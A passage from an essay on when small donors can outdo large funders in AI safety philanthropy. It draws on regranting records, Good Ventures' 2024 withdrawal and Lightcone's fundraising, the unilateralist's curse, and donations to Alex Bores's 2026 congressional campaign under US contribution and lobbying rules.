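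Becker had several guesses about why. In-person conversations probably produce more leads than a list of talented contacts, and Becker had been fairly isolated that year. People also don't actively look for things a friend could fund. And $50,000 was too little to act on the most valuable kind of tip, that some excellent person should start an organisation.

Becker still thought the grants were good. Nearly all the recipients got their first money from Becker, and most later received significant funding from others. Three recipients, who got $10,450 in total, asked for funding only because Becker encouraged them to. A large funder that waits for applications wouldn't have heard from them, and a small donor could have funded all three.

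Becker also expected returns to fall quickly as a regrantor used up the few good opportunities they knew of. The same applies to people donating their own money, so a donor's first gift may be a poor guide to how much good their tenth will do.

### When a reference would do

Private knowledge gives a donor an advantage only if it is accurate and a grantmaker wouldn't have acted on it anyway. In the example from the start, a large funder's last $50,000 bought half a year of useful research. Call that amount *m*. Let *p* be the amount of useful research that the donor's colleague would really do with $50,000, and *q* the chance that the funder would otherwise have paid for it. If the funder would have paid, funging makes the gift worth *m*. On average, the gift is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*p* + *qm*, and it beats the funder's last $50,000 by

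(1 − *q*)(*p* − *m*)

For the unknown researcher in that example, who would do a full year of useful work, the gain is half a year. If there was an even chance that the funder would have paid, the gain falls to a quarter of a year. If the donor has overrated a friend who will do only 0.4 years of useful work, the gift does less good than giving the money to the funder. The loss is larger if nobody else would have funded the friend, because the other funders were right to decline.

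Donors can easily underestimate *q*, because grantmakers ask for references and some of them work in the field too. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote that its part-time grantmakers usually included people actively working on AI safety. Regrantors also rely on other people's judgement. In 2026 Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, and described the assessment behind it as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", whom a large funder could also have asked.

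A funder can't always learn what insiders know by asking them. In a discussion of conflicts of interest among funders, one participant described a board member who knows that something very bad has happened inside a charity but has to keep it confidential. A funder that asks this person for a reference may learn nothing useful, while the board member can still decide not to donate. This helps the board member avoid a bad donation but doesn't help them find a good one.

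If a grantmaker would act on the donor's information, the donor can just tell them. Todd recommended this to people who couldn't afford to support a promising acquaintance themselves. A tip requires almost nothing from the donor and can direct far more money than the donor has. Manifund plans to look for projects more actively, perhaps with a referral programme, which would make tips easier to use.

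Telling a fund about a colleague is a poor substitute for donating directly when the colleague has to accept another job next week, or when the sum is too small to be worth the fund's time. It also fails if the fund hears everything the donor knows and still disagrees, which was probably Ngo's situation. Ngo doesn't mention any hidden facts about Kulveit or Janus, but had an opinion about whose ideas might prove useful, formed partly through long discussions with them. A grantmaker with different views on alignment could listen to all of this and reasonably decline to fund them.

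A donor can also combine the two. Becker sometimes made a small regrant just to give other funders a credible sign of interest. Someone with $2,000 could do the same by paying for a colleague's first few weeks of work and explaining the decision to a fund that can afford the rest.

### Friendship, shared views and conflicts

Ngo says that Kulveit's group, Janus and Sahil are among the people he has his most productive research discussions with. This is good evidence that they help him think, but weaker evidence that their work will help anyone else, because people often find a discussion productive when they already share assumptions. There may not be much better evidence in research with no agreed measure of progress, but a donor who relies on it should expect to be wrong often.

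Having money to give can also make a donor's impressions of people less reliable. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post about the donations expected from Anthropic's staff, quotes James Özden, who worked at a foundation, on how people "agree with your ideas more and even laugh at your jokes". If colleagues know that a donor funds people after good conversations, the conversations may get better without the research improving. Becker had worried that people would behave differently towards a regrantor but noticed only a little of this. Someone giving away several hundred thousand dollars might notice more, or might fail to notice because they enjoy the treatment.

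Conflicts of interest matter more when the money belongs to someone else. Any donor who overrates a friend does less good than they could have, but a regrantor who does so also misuses other people's money. Manifund's records include a $15,000 regrant from Ngo in October 2025 to a residency at Groundless, apparently the same project he had supported personally through Sahil. Backing a project twice isn't improper, but the second gift isn't independent evidence that the project is good.

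Regrantors usually publish their reasons, which helps. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000 to Lightcone, disclosed that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Becker found that the fear of looking foolish to professional peers led to much more careful choices than private giving had. A private donor normally faces no such pressure, but can create some by publishing a list of gifts with the reasons for each, as Ngo did.

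### People the donor hasn't met

Giving to acquaintances leaves out equally good people whom the donor hasn't met. Professional grantmakers have a similar problem. According to a series of posts criticising AI safety funders, nearly all of the funders' grantmaking experience comes from within effective altruism, and they assess most AI governance applications without formal criteria. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), the May post on giving before the new wealth arrives, therefore calls for donors with different social networks. If a donor's friends are mostly people whom grantmakers already know, the donor adds little.

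New programmes for small grants don't necessarily bring in many new reviewers. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, run by a team that wants to publish information about projects, including references and endorsements. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, the first reviewers were Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all already Manifund regrantors.

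Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has tried accepting applications from strangers. By July 2026 Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety, and was still accepting applications through an online document. Gao asked applicants for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and asked them to avoid "academia grantspeak". Manifund helps with the logistics and describes the programme as a pilot for having regrantors at AI companies fund part of their regranting budgets themselves.

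Gao's method relies on knowing the subject rather than the applicants. That gives strangers a chance, but Gao can't learn much from a written idea about whether the applicant finishes what they start, which a former colleague would know. The $100,000 total is at the top of the small-donor range, though anyone who gives $10,000 a year could make one such grant. It is too early to tell how the ten grants have turned out.

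### How many small donors know enough?

There seems to be no good count of small donors with useful private knowledge. Becker's record suggests that even well-connected people rarely have it. Many who do have it may not want to use it. *Incoming money*, which draws on conversations with Anthropic employees about their giving, reports that most would rather find a fund manager they trust than assess charities themselves, partly because they work such long hours. One commenter objected that existing funds think too much alike, so sending all donations through them would mean fewer experiments and less risk-taking. That is a good reason to want more kinds of funds, but busy employees would still lack the time to evaluate researchers themselves.

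Ngo also doesn't encourage anyone to donate, even to his own recipients, unless they already have a few million dollars in assets, which would exclude nearly all small donors. He thinks people with influence should make decisions from a feeling of abundance rather than scarcity. A commenter replied that this rules out almost everyone in developed countries, and that plenty of people feel secure with much less.

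A donor outside the field doesn't have this advantage. Reading researchers' posts and papers doesn't provide it, because grantmakers can read them too. At most, such a donor will probably know an exceptional engineer or civil servant who wants to move into AI safety. The donor can vouch for that person's ability and reliability, but usually can't judge whether the planned work would be useful. The donor could write a strong reference for a BlueDot career grant and leave that judgment to someone better placed to make it.

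## Controversial grantees: Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A small donor without private knowledge may still have an advantage when a large funder knows all about a project but doesn't want to be responsible for it. A test of this came in June 2024, when Good Ventures stopped supporting several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had been recommending.

### What Good Ventures dropped

Good Ventures said in a short statement that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had added new areas quickly, and each took up its leaders' time and energy. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" to. Good Ventures added that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that it hoped other donors would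 take on some of them.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, gave only one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Todd later drew up a list for AI safety, in categories of Todd's own:

- many think tanks that lean Republican (Todd's example is the Foundation for American Innovation)
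- problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, including whether digital minds are sentient and how to regulate explosive growth
- the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and includes Lightcone, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality
- outreach to high-school students, such as the Non-Trivial programme

Other groups were short of Good Ventures' money for more ordinary reasons. Many think tanks outside the US didn't want to look as if an American organisation was influencing them. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess technical research, and had decided that some work, including most research on agent foundations, was below its bar. (Foundations also can't contribute to political campaigns.)

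Todd guessed that many groups on this longer list had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that the funding bar for the groups on it was 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier calculations, these groups were getting between a third and two thirds of the money needed to bring them level with everybody else. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million and gave more than $19 million, but Todd thought this still left gaps.

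Many readers of the announcement concluded that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. In the discussion under Berger's post, he replied that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed other things that risky grants use up: "energy, attention, stress, political influence". He also felt responsible for what his money funded. He no longer wanted to see "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid". He didn't want to be responsible for the rationality community any more, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

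That last remark is very encouraging for other donors, because it shows that Moskovitz was willing to give up something that might well do good. Some of the other exclusions reflected doubts about whether the work was worth funding. On insect welfare, he wrote that he could be convinced it was worth funding ahead of work for chickens, cows or pigs, "but I haven't been yet".

### Who paid for Lightcone

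Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. It had begun to lose Open Philanthropy's support before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes $2.96 million in support over two years, mostly for LessWrong, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

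Lightcone had also relied on SFF and the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in 2022, and Lightcone had to return about half of what it had received from the foundation. SFF continued to help, but about half of its recommenders had to recuse themselves because of their ties to Lightcone. Tallinn had advanced money for the settlement with FTX's estate, and was recovering $1.29 million of it by paying only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, estimated very roughly that only a sixth of its 2022 funding was still available by late 2024.

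Habryka then asked the public for $3 million, warning that with less than $2 million Lightcone would probably have to close or make very large cuts. The appeal had raised just over $2.1 million when it ended in January 2025. (An earlier Lightcone appeal on Manifund raised $82,005 toward a $1 million goal.) A year later Lightcone needed $1.4 million to survive and $2 million to carry on as before. Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page for that round, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), records $1,457,155, not counting gifts made by other routes.

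LessWrong publishes a list of Lightcone's donors, with amounts for 73 of them. Together they have given about $4.43 million.

| Total given by each donor | Donors | Combined amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 million | 2 | $1,993,000 | 45% |
| $100,000 to $308,000 | 9 | $1,529,000 | 35% |
| $10,000 to $87,000 | 22 | $747,000 | 17% |
| $1,000 to $8,000 | 40 | $157,000 | 4% |

The list is incomplete because another 27 donors, who gave at least $5,000 each, appear without amounts. It also seems to add up several years of gifts, so some people in the second row may never have given $100,000 in a single year. The two largest donors are Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, who made their fortunes in cryptocurrency and each gave $1 million in 2023, before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. Habryka is the fourth largest, at $290,750.

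Small donors couldn't have replaced Open Philanthropy by themselves. The 62 people on the list who gave less than $100,000 supplied about $900,000 in total, less than half of what Lightcone needs for one year. Nine donors gave 63% of the money that didn't come from McCaleb or Buterin. The advantage here belonged mainly to medium donors and a few richer people.

Smaller gifts may still have made a difference in January 2025. The appeal passed the $2 million threshold by little more than $100,000. If the threshold was as sharp as Habryka thought, a few dozen people giving several thousand dollars each could have decided whether Lightcone continued in anything like its existing form, though none of them could have known this when they gave. In the next round, SFF also offered a small match, which *My 2025 donations (so far)* describes as open until the end of March 2026. The match was originally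 25%, but Tallinn's recovery of the settlement money cut it to 12.5%, so a $1,000 gift brought in another $125.

### The exclusions since then

Good Ventures partly reversed its position on 1 October 2025. Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote in an addition to *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, more recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. The addition didn't mention the rationality community or high-school outreach. Habryka wrote late that year that Coefficient still seemed to have some kind of blacklist covering Lightcone, and there seems to have been no public reversal since.

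Coefficient can also use other donors' money to fund work that Good Ventures excludes. In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), its chief executive describes supporting funders other than Good Ventures as a major change of direction. Coefficient reported more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, and it doesn't have to follow Moskovitz's preferences when spending that money. Habryka doubted, however, that staff who depend on Good Ventures for most of their budget would ignore those preferences when advising other donors.

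Moskovitz now also gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, which shares its name with Lightcone, an organisation Good Ventures wouldn't fund. This doesn't establish that his money can reach Lightcone or similar groups. But digital minds and some conservative policy groups are eligible again, and the field has several more funders, so Todd's multiple of 1.5 to 3 is probably too high for much of the original list. The rationality community is the most likely exception.

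### A risk that grows with the donor

Shulman had explained in 2016 why a large funder might sensibly refuse a grant that a smaller donor should make. A $50,000 grant helps the grantee about as much whoever gives it. But if the grant causes a scandal, the donor may lose influence, good staff or the trust of other grantees, and a donor with a bigger programme has more to lose. Shulman gave the example of a foundation that pays for critical study of religious texts while seeking religious leaders' cooperation on another project. The leaders' anger could ruin that project, but wouldn't matter to a donor who had no such project.

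Imagine a $50,000 grant that would do as much good as $100,000 spent at the ordinary margin. The gain from making it is *G* = $50,000. There is also a chance *p* of one in 1,000 that it causes a scandal and ruins a full year of the donor's programme, worth *S*. The expected net gain is

*G* − *pS*

| Donor's yearly giving | Expected loss from scandal | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50 | $49,950 |
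| $1 million | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1,000,000 | −$950,000 |

Although the grant is the same in every row and the four donors agree about how much good it would do, the first two are right to make it and the billion-dollar funder is right to refuse it. The invented risk is severe, but a milder scandal would give the same figures if it were more likely, for instance a one in 50 chance of losing 5% of a year's work.

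Donors don't have to be very small to have this advantage. In this example, the donor giving $1 million keeps nearly all of the gain, and anyone giving less than $50 million a year comes out ahead. The advantage is mostly one that other donors have over Coefficient, and medium donors can use it to fund much larger projects than small donors can.

A large funder can't easily solve the problem by putting someone else in charge of the money. Moskovitz wrote that he had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker so that Good Ventures could say its choices were "out of our hands", but his team told him that critics wouldn't accept this. As an example, he cited Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney whom many residents strongly disliked. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant "for totally unrelated work" to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin,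 but people in the city still blamed him, and a public statement helped only a little.

An individual can avoid most of this because few journalists care where an engineer donates $5,000. Donors who work, or hope to work, in politics or government are one exception. A public gift to a controversial group could put their careers at risk, and those careers may be worth much more to AI safety than the gift.

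### Depending on one funder

Shulman also thought that relying on a single funder harms charities. Analysts may hesitate to publish results that the funder won't like, and researchers may choose projects to impress one grantmaker. Outsiders may dismiss an advocacy group as speaking for its funder, even if it makes its own decisions. When a charity has several funders, their individual biases partly cancel out.

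US tax law is a smaller reason for a charity to have many donors. To keep the favourable status of a "public charity", a nonprofit normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, government or other public charities, and any one donor's gift counts only up to 2% of the total. If a charity gets $900,000 from one person and $100,000 in small gifts, only $20,000 of the large gift counts. Its public support is then 12%, so it has to rely on a looser test, which requires 10% and other supporting facts. Shulman doubted that the status was essential in many cases, particularly if giving it up allowed a charity to expand much more. He also noted that the issue often doesn't arise, as with gifts to a programme inside a university.

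The greatest danger of relying on one large funder is that it leaves. If a charity gets 80% of its income from one funder, and that funder has a 10% chance of stopping each year, the charity has a 10% chance each year of losing most of its budget. A charity with 50 equal donors, each with the same 10% chance of stopping, loses 10% of its income in an average year but almost never more than 25%, which it can plan for. Having many donors protects a charity less if they all depend on AI shares or would all leave after the same scandal.

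Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was also affected, because Good Ventures had supported much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. As with Lightcone, another rich donor covered the largest gap. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

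Dependence on one funder can also make it harder to find others. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his work on systems for bringing in new donors, and that its staff had discouraged him from doing it. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear this and that he too wanted the field to have more funders. Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures "a structural risk", and suggested that spreading it across more funders would also reduce the demands on Good Ventures' time. On that view, somebody who gives $10,000 to an organisation that Good Ventures still supports does a little to protect the organisation, and also makes it slightly easier for Good Ventures to keep funding it.

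### Damage to everyone else

Shulman's argument is weaker than it seems because a small donor's grant can still damage the field, even if the donor's own reputation is safe. Shulman accepted this, and wrote that donors would still have to consider risks to the wider movement. If a $50,000 grant leads to a scandal about AI safety researchers, politicians may stop listening to all of them, including the ones Coefficient funds.

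One participant in the discussion under Berger's post doubted that spreading controversial work among more funders would protect anyone. The participant argued that other funders might care less than Good Ventures about the movement's reputation, and that newspapers still called Lighthaven an effective altruism venue even though Open Philanthropy wasn't supporting it. After the collapse of FTX, which was founded by fellow donor Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF), outsiders saw Moskovitz as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'", he wrote. He still thought that having more funders reduced some of the risks "some of the time".

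The calculation above therefore needs another term, *F*, for the damage the scandal would do to the rest of the field. The net gain becomes *G* − *p*(*S* + *F*). With *G* at $50,000 and *p* at one in 1,000, a small donor should refuse the grant if the scandal would do more than about $50 million of damage. The field will spend about $1.85 billion this year, so that limit is under 3% of a year's spending. A donor who counts only the $50 risk to their own giving could easily make a grant that does more harm than good.

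It is hard to predict which grants will cause that sort of damage. Another participant pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had concerned work that Good Ventures still funded, rather than the areas it was leaving. Habryka argued that curiosity about strange questions had attracted Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb in the first place, so dropping those questions might drive away both money and talent. Moskovitz found that counterintuitive and thought a different approach could have attracted a much larger coalition, but neither had data that could settle the disagreement.

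### When any one donor can say yes

Many donors considering the same harmful project also face the unilateralist's curse. Even if they are all careful and well-meaning, some will overestimate the project's value, and the most optimistic donor decides whether it gets funded.

Let a project's true value be −1, so that the world is better off without it. Each donor estimates the value with a standard error of 1, and funds the project if the estimate is above zero. A donor has to be wrong by more than one standard error to do that, which happens 16% of the time. If there are ten independent donors and any one of them can pay, the chance that at least one does is

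1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%

With 30 donors, the chance is more than 99%. More donors make it more likely that somebody overrates the project, even if each of them is just as careful. A founder whom several funds have turned down has good reason to keep asking individuals, which makes the problem worse.

The chance is 82% only if the donors make independent mistakes. People who read the same forum posts tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten estimates were identical, the chance would be 16% again. The curse also matters only for projects that can do harm. If a project would merely achieve nothing, the donor who funds it wastes some money and nobody else is worse off.

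The curse is weaker when a project costs too much for one donor to fund alone. If the project needs money from three of the ten donors, the chance that enough of them agree falls from 82% to about 20%, and if it needs five, the chance falls to about 1%. Lightcone needed well over a million dollars a year, so a single enthusiast with $5,000 could not have kept it open. The curse is most dangerous with cheap projects that one person can pay for, such as a provocative publicity campaign, and small donors also have the most freedom with these projects.

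Donors can reduce the problem by requiring a higher estimate before they act alone. In the example, if each of the ten funds the project only when their estimate is above about 1.1, the chance that anyone funds the bad project drops back to 16%. A good project, with a true value of +1, still has a better than 99% chance of being funded by at least one of them. If the donors averaged their independent estimates before deciding, the bad project would be funded less than once in a thousand tries. So it's worth talking to other potential donors before making a risky grant, especially the ones who said no.

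Even a group's supporters sometimes doubt that it does good overall. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom LessWrong lists as giving $70,000 to Lightcone, considered that powerful people might take AI risk less seriously because they associated it with "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". If so, he wrote, this might outweigh all the good Lightcone had done. He gave anyway because he thought the organisation had high standards of honesty and expected it to be a force for good.

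### Why did the others say no?

A refusal is evidence that a project is bad only if the funder would have said yes to a good one. Suppose a donor thinks a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, then learns that another funder turned it down. If that funder made an independent estimate like the ones above, the chance that the project is harmful rises from 50% to 84%. If the funder would have refused in any case to protect its own image, the chance stays at 50%. If the donor thinks these two explanations of the refusal are equally likely, the chance is 67%.

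Good Ventures' decision about Lightcone seems closer to the second case. Habryka complained that it had blacklisted a whole community instead of judging what each organisation did for AI safety. Moskovitz answered that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", since he couldn't know every grantee. Such a broad exclusion is weak evidence about any particular organisation. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, wrote that LessWrong had probably been strongly positive for AI safety, and that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options.

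This doesn't quite amount to a professional endorsement of funding LessWrong. Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support, and Rose wasn't sure what it would have decided. Rose also suspected that extra money did less good at LessWrong than at many other grantees, since unpaid users write most of what people read there.

Donors can ask a funder for its reasons, but may not get them. Moskovitz didn't want to explain specific decisions in public because people used the details to attack him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". One participant wished that Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy had described the hazards of the areas they were leaving, so that other donors could watch for them. Donors may learn more by asking a grantmaker privately, particularly if they ask whether anything about the project worried the staff, rather than why the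 foundation said no.

Todd recommended asking around for criticism before giving to any group on the list. Criticism of Lightcone isn't hard to find. Mikhail Samin, who is listed among its donors of at least $5,000, has advised others not to give, arguing that LessWrong could run on far less than Lightcone spends and that some people regret their donations. Some people think the campus is worth much more than the website, while others think the reverse. A donor with $5,000 can read these arguments in an evening. If nobody has criticised a group in public, the donor would have to find two or three people who know its work and have chosen not to support it.

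## Contribution caps and conflicts of interest: the Alex Bores campaign and METR

Good Ventures chose to stop funding Lightcone and could reverse that decision, but sometimes rules limit what a rich donor can give. US election law caps what anyone may give to a candidate, and some organisations turn down money from people whose employer creates a conflict of interest. In these cases, an ordinary donor may be able to give something a billionaire can't. Alex Bores's 2026 run for Congress is a good test of this because people worried about AI supported him with both capped and uncapped money.

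### How many donors make a million dollars

Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the few laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2025 he announced he was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Neyman (2025) gave him a 20% chance of winning in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, and called the campaign one of the best opportunities to reduce existential risk from AI that Neyman had seen.

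Each US citizen or permanent resident could give Bores $3,500 for the Democratic primary in June and $3,500 for the general election in November. The district is so Democratic that the primary would decide the seat, and Bores couldn't spend general-election money on the primary. Raising $1 million for the primary therefore took 286 people giving the maximum, compared with 143 if he could have spent each person's full $7,000 on it.

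Neyman at first recommended giving the full $7,000 anyway. Campaigns use early fundraising totals to attract endorsements, and Neyman guessed that this accounted for 50% to 60% of a gift's value. Money for the general election counted toward those totals, and donors would get it back if Bores lost the primary. So, given Neyman's estimate of Bores's chances in the primary, the extra $3,500 had at least half the usual effect for a fifth of the expected cost. By April 2026 the last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary had passed, and *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (Neyman, 2026) suggested giving only $3,500.

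Bores had raised $2.2 million by the end of 2025, more than any rival. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores' donations come from NY-12* (2026) reports that almost half came from California and 17% from Berkeley alone, where many AI safety researchers live. The campaign manager for Micah Lasher, the eventual winner, used this against him, joking that "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts".

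Nobody seems to have published a total for donors motivated by AI safety. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found $254,000 in direct gifts from 45 Anthropic employees and $86,000 from 16 OpenAI employees in federal filings up to June 2026. Together they gave $340,000, or about $5,600 each. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* also found donors at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours, so the true total is higher.

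### The money without a cap

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made Bores its main target. Wealthy people on the other side soon used super PACs to support him.

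| Money | Amount | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gifts to Bores from 61 Anthropic and OpenAI employees | $340,000 | $3,500 each per election |
| Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic, to a pro-Bores super PAC | $790,000 | None |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the super PAC Public First | $1 million | None |
| Five other Anthropic employees, to Public First | $2.2 million | None |
| All spending by pro-safety super PACs for Bores | About $19 million | None |
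| Leading the Future's spending against Bores | About $8 million | None |
| Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | $10 million | None |

The last three figures come from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), though Mission Local puts the spending against Bores at $6 million. Public First also supports other candidates, but Bores was its main cause this year. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) also reports a $3.5 million pledge from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic.

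Direct gifts from AI company staff came to less than 2% of what the super PACs spent on Bores's behalf. Ziegler gave three times as much as 45 Anthropic colleagues combined gave to the campaign itself.

A dollar in the campaign's own account is still worth more than a dollar in a super PAC's. The candidate can spend it on staff, events or whatever message is working, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs and can embarrass the candidate it is trying to help. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates usually want their campaigns fully funded first and super PAC support second.

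Nobody knows how much more a campaign dollar does than a super PAC dollar, but suppose it does three times as much. Ziegler's $790,000 then did as much as $263,000 in direct gifts, which would take 75 people giving $3,500 each. So a rich donor can still get around the cap, but has to spend more for the same effect. The cap gives small donors more political influence per dollar, on up to $3,500 per contested election. That advantage only matters to someone who would otherwise have given to a super PAC.

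A candidate who raises a lot directly on the first day shows party leaders that many people are willing to fund the campaign. A super PAC can't easily send the same signal, because its money may come from one enormous cheque.

### What happened to the value of a gift

In October 2025, Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, or about 0.04 points for every $3,500. In April, Neyman estimated the effect of $3,500 at a little over 0.01 points, about a quarter as much.

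Part of the fall came from losing the fundraising signal. Neyman had also cut his estimate of the votes that $3,500 would win from about 12 to five, because Bores had raised more than expected and outside groups were spending much more. Uncapped money had therefore made capped gifts less valuable, even when both supported the same candidate. Neyman still thought the campaign was the best available use of money for AI safety, partly because Bores's chances had risen to 30%. Leading the Future's attacks had brought Bores sympathetic national coverage, which Neyman thought had helped him more than the advertisements had hurt him.

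Lasher won on 23 June. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) gives a count from late that night, with Lasher at 40,106 votes (39%) and Bores at 35,822 (35%), a gap of 4,284. At five votes per $3,500 donation, closing the gap would have taken 857 more donors and $3 million. At Neyman's earlier rate of 12 votes, it would have taken about 357 donors and $1.25 million.

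Bores's loss doesn't make the gifts a mistake, since Neyman always thought he would probably lose. The size of the gap is more informative, because Neyman's case in April relied partly on the chance that fewer than a thousand votes would decide the race. At the April rate, a thousand votes would have taken $700,000 in total from 200 donors. Finding 200 donors among people who work on AI safety was plausible, but finding 857 would have been much harder.

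The $700-per-vote estimate also can't apply to super PAC money. If it did, the $19 million spent for Bores would have won him about 27,000 votes, three quarters of his total. Some of that money probably did very little. This fits the claim that direct gifts are worth more, but it could also mean that all spending had reached diminishing returns.

It is harder to judge what a victory would have achieved. According to Rogelberg, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. If he does, electing Bores instead would have made less difference than electing him over an opponent of regulation. Neyman expected Bores to be unusual in understanding AI safety and making it his first priority. That could matter a lot when Congress drafts a bill, but Lasher's pledge still reduces what was at stake.

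Giving also carried a career risk that didn't depend much on the amount. Federal records name everyone who gives a candidate more than $200 in total. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants for donating to Democrats, and warned AI policy researchers without a recent history of such gifts that giving $250 wasn't worth the risk. One commenter thought people worried too much about this, but another had heard from government staff that applicants' donations really were checked. If so, someone who may want a federal job has reason to give either enough to justify the risk or nothing.

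People in the district could also volunteer, and volunteer hours have no cap. Neyman guessed that canvassing or phoning strangers won one vote for every five to ten hours, while talking to voters the volunteer knew won about one vote an hour. On those guesses, a Manhattan resident who spent five hours talking to voters they knew could help the campaign as much as someone who donated $3,500.

### What foundations and charities can't do

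Small donors' advantage in politics comes partly from rules that apply to institutions of any size. The table lists the main ones for federal elections and lobbying.

| Giver | To a candidate | To a super PAC | For lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual citizen or permanent resident | $3,500 per election | Any amount | Any amount |
| 501(c)(4) | Nothing | Any amount, if politics isn't its main activity | Any amount |
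| Public charity, a kind of 501(c)(3) | Nothing | Nothing | A limited amount |
| Private foundation, also a 501(c)(3) | Nothing | Nothing | Effectively nothing |

No 501(c)(3) may support or oppose a candidate, and one that does can lose its tax exemption. Under the clearer of the two tests that limit lobbying by public charities, a charity can spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of anything above that, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its work can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying:

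$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person or family, pays a heavy tax on anything it spends on lobbying. It may fund a 501(c)(4)'s other work, such as research or education, but it has to monitor how the recipient spends the grant, and many foundations avoid making such grants for that reason. It can also make a general grant to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark any of the money for lobbying.

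These rules restrict the foundation but not its founder, Moskovitz, who can give a candidate up to $3,500, like anybody else, and any amount to a super PAC. A funder can also set up its own 501(c)(4). A commenter on Neyman's update suggested that Coefficient's 501(c)(4) arm give Bores $1 million. Another pointed out that this would be illegal, but that the arm could give the money to a super PAC such as Public First.

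So Coefficient cannot legally give to Bores. It could legally pay for advertisements that support him, but refrains out of caution. The commenter who suggested the gift understood that Coefficient avoids candidates mostly to protect its reputation, and later worried that Coefficient's support might put off populist voters. Neither the law nor caution completely prevents large funders from supporting lobbying. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI. Small donors have the clearest advantage in direct gifts to candidates, because Coefficient could not remove that advantage by changing its policy. Their advantage in funding 501(c)(4)s lasts only while large funders hold back.

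### The price of giving up the deduction

Gifts to a candidate or a super PAC, like gifts to a 501(c)(4), aren't tax-deductible. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given to charity, giving a charity $5,385 costs the donor $3,500, the same as giving $3,500 to Bores.

$3,500 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $5,385

The political gift has to do about 54% more good per dollar to break even. Todd estimated an advantage of 1.5 to 3 times for groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund, so this would cancel the whole advantage at the low end of his range and about half of it at the high end.

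Some small donors lose less of a tax deduction than large donors do by giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity. Since 2026, people who itemise can deduct only the part of their charitable gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income. An itemiser who earns $300,000 and gives $1,500 in total therefore pays the same tax whether the money goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4).

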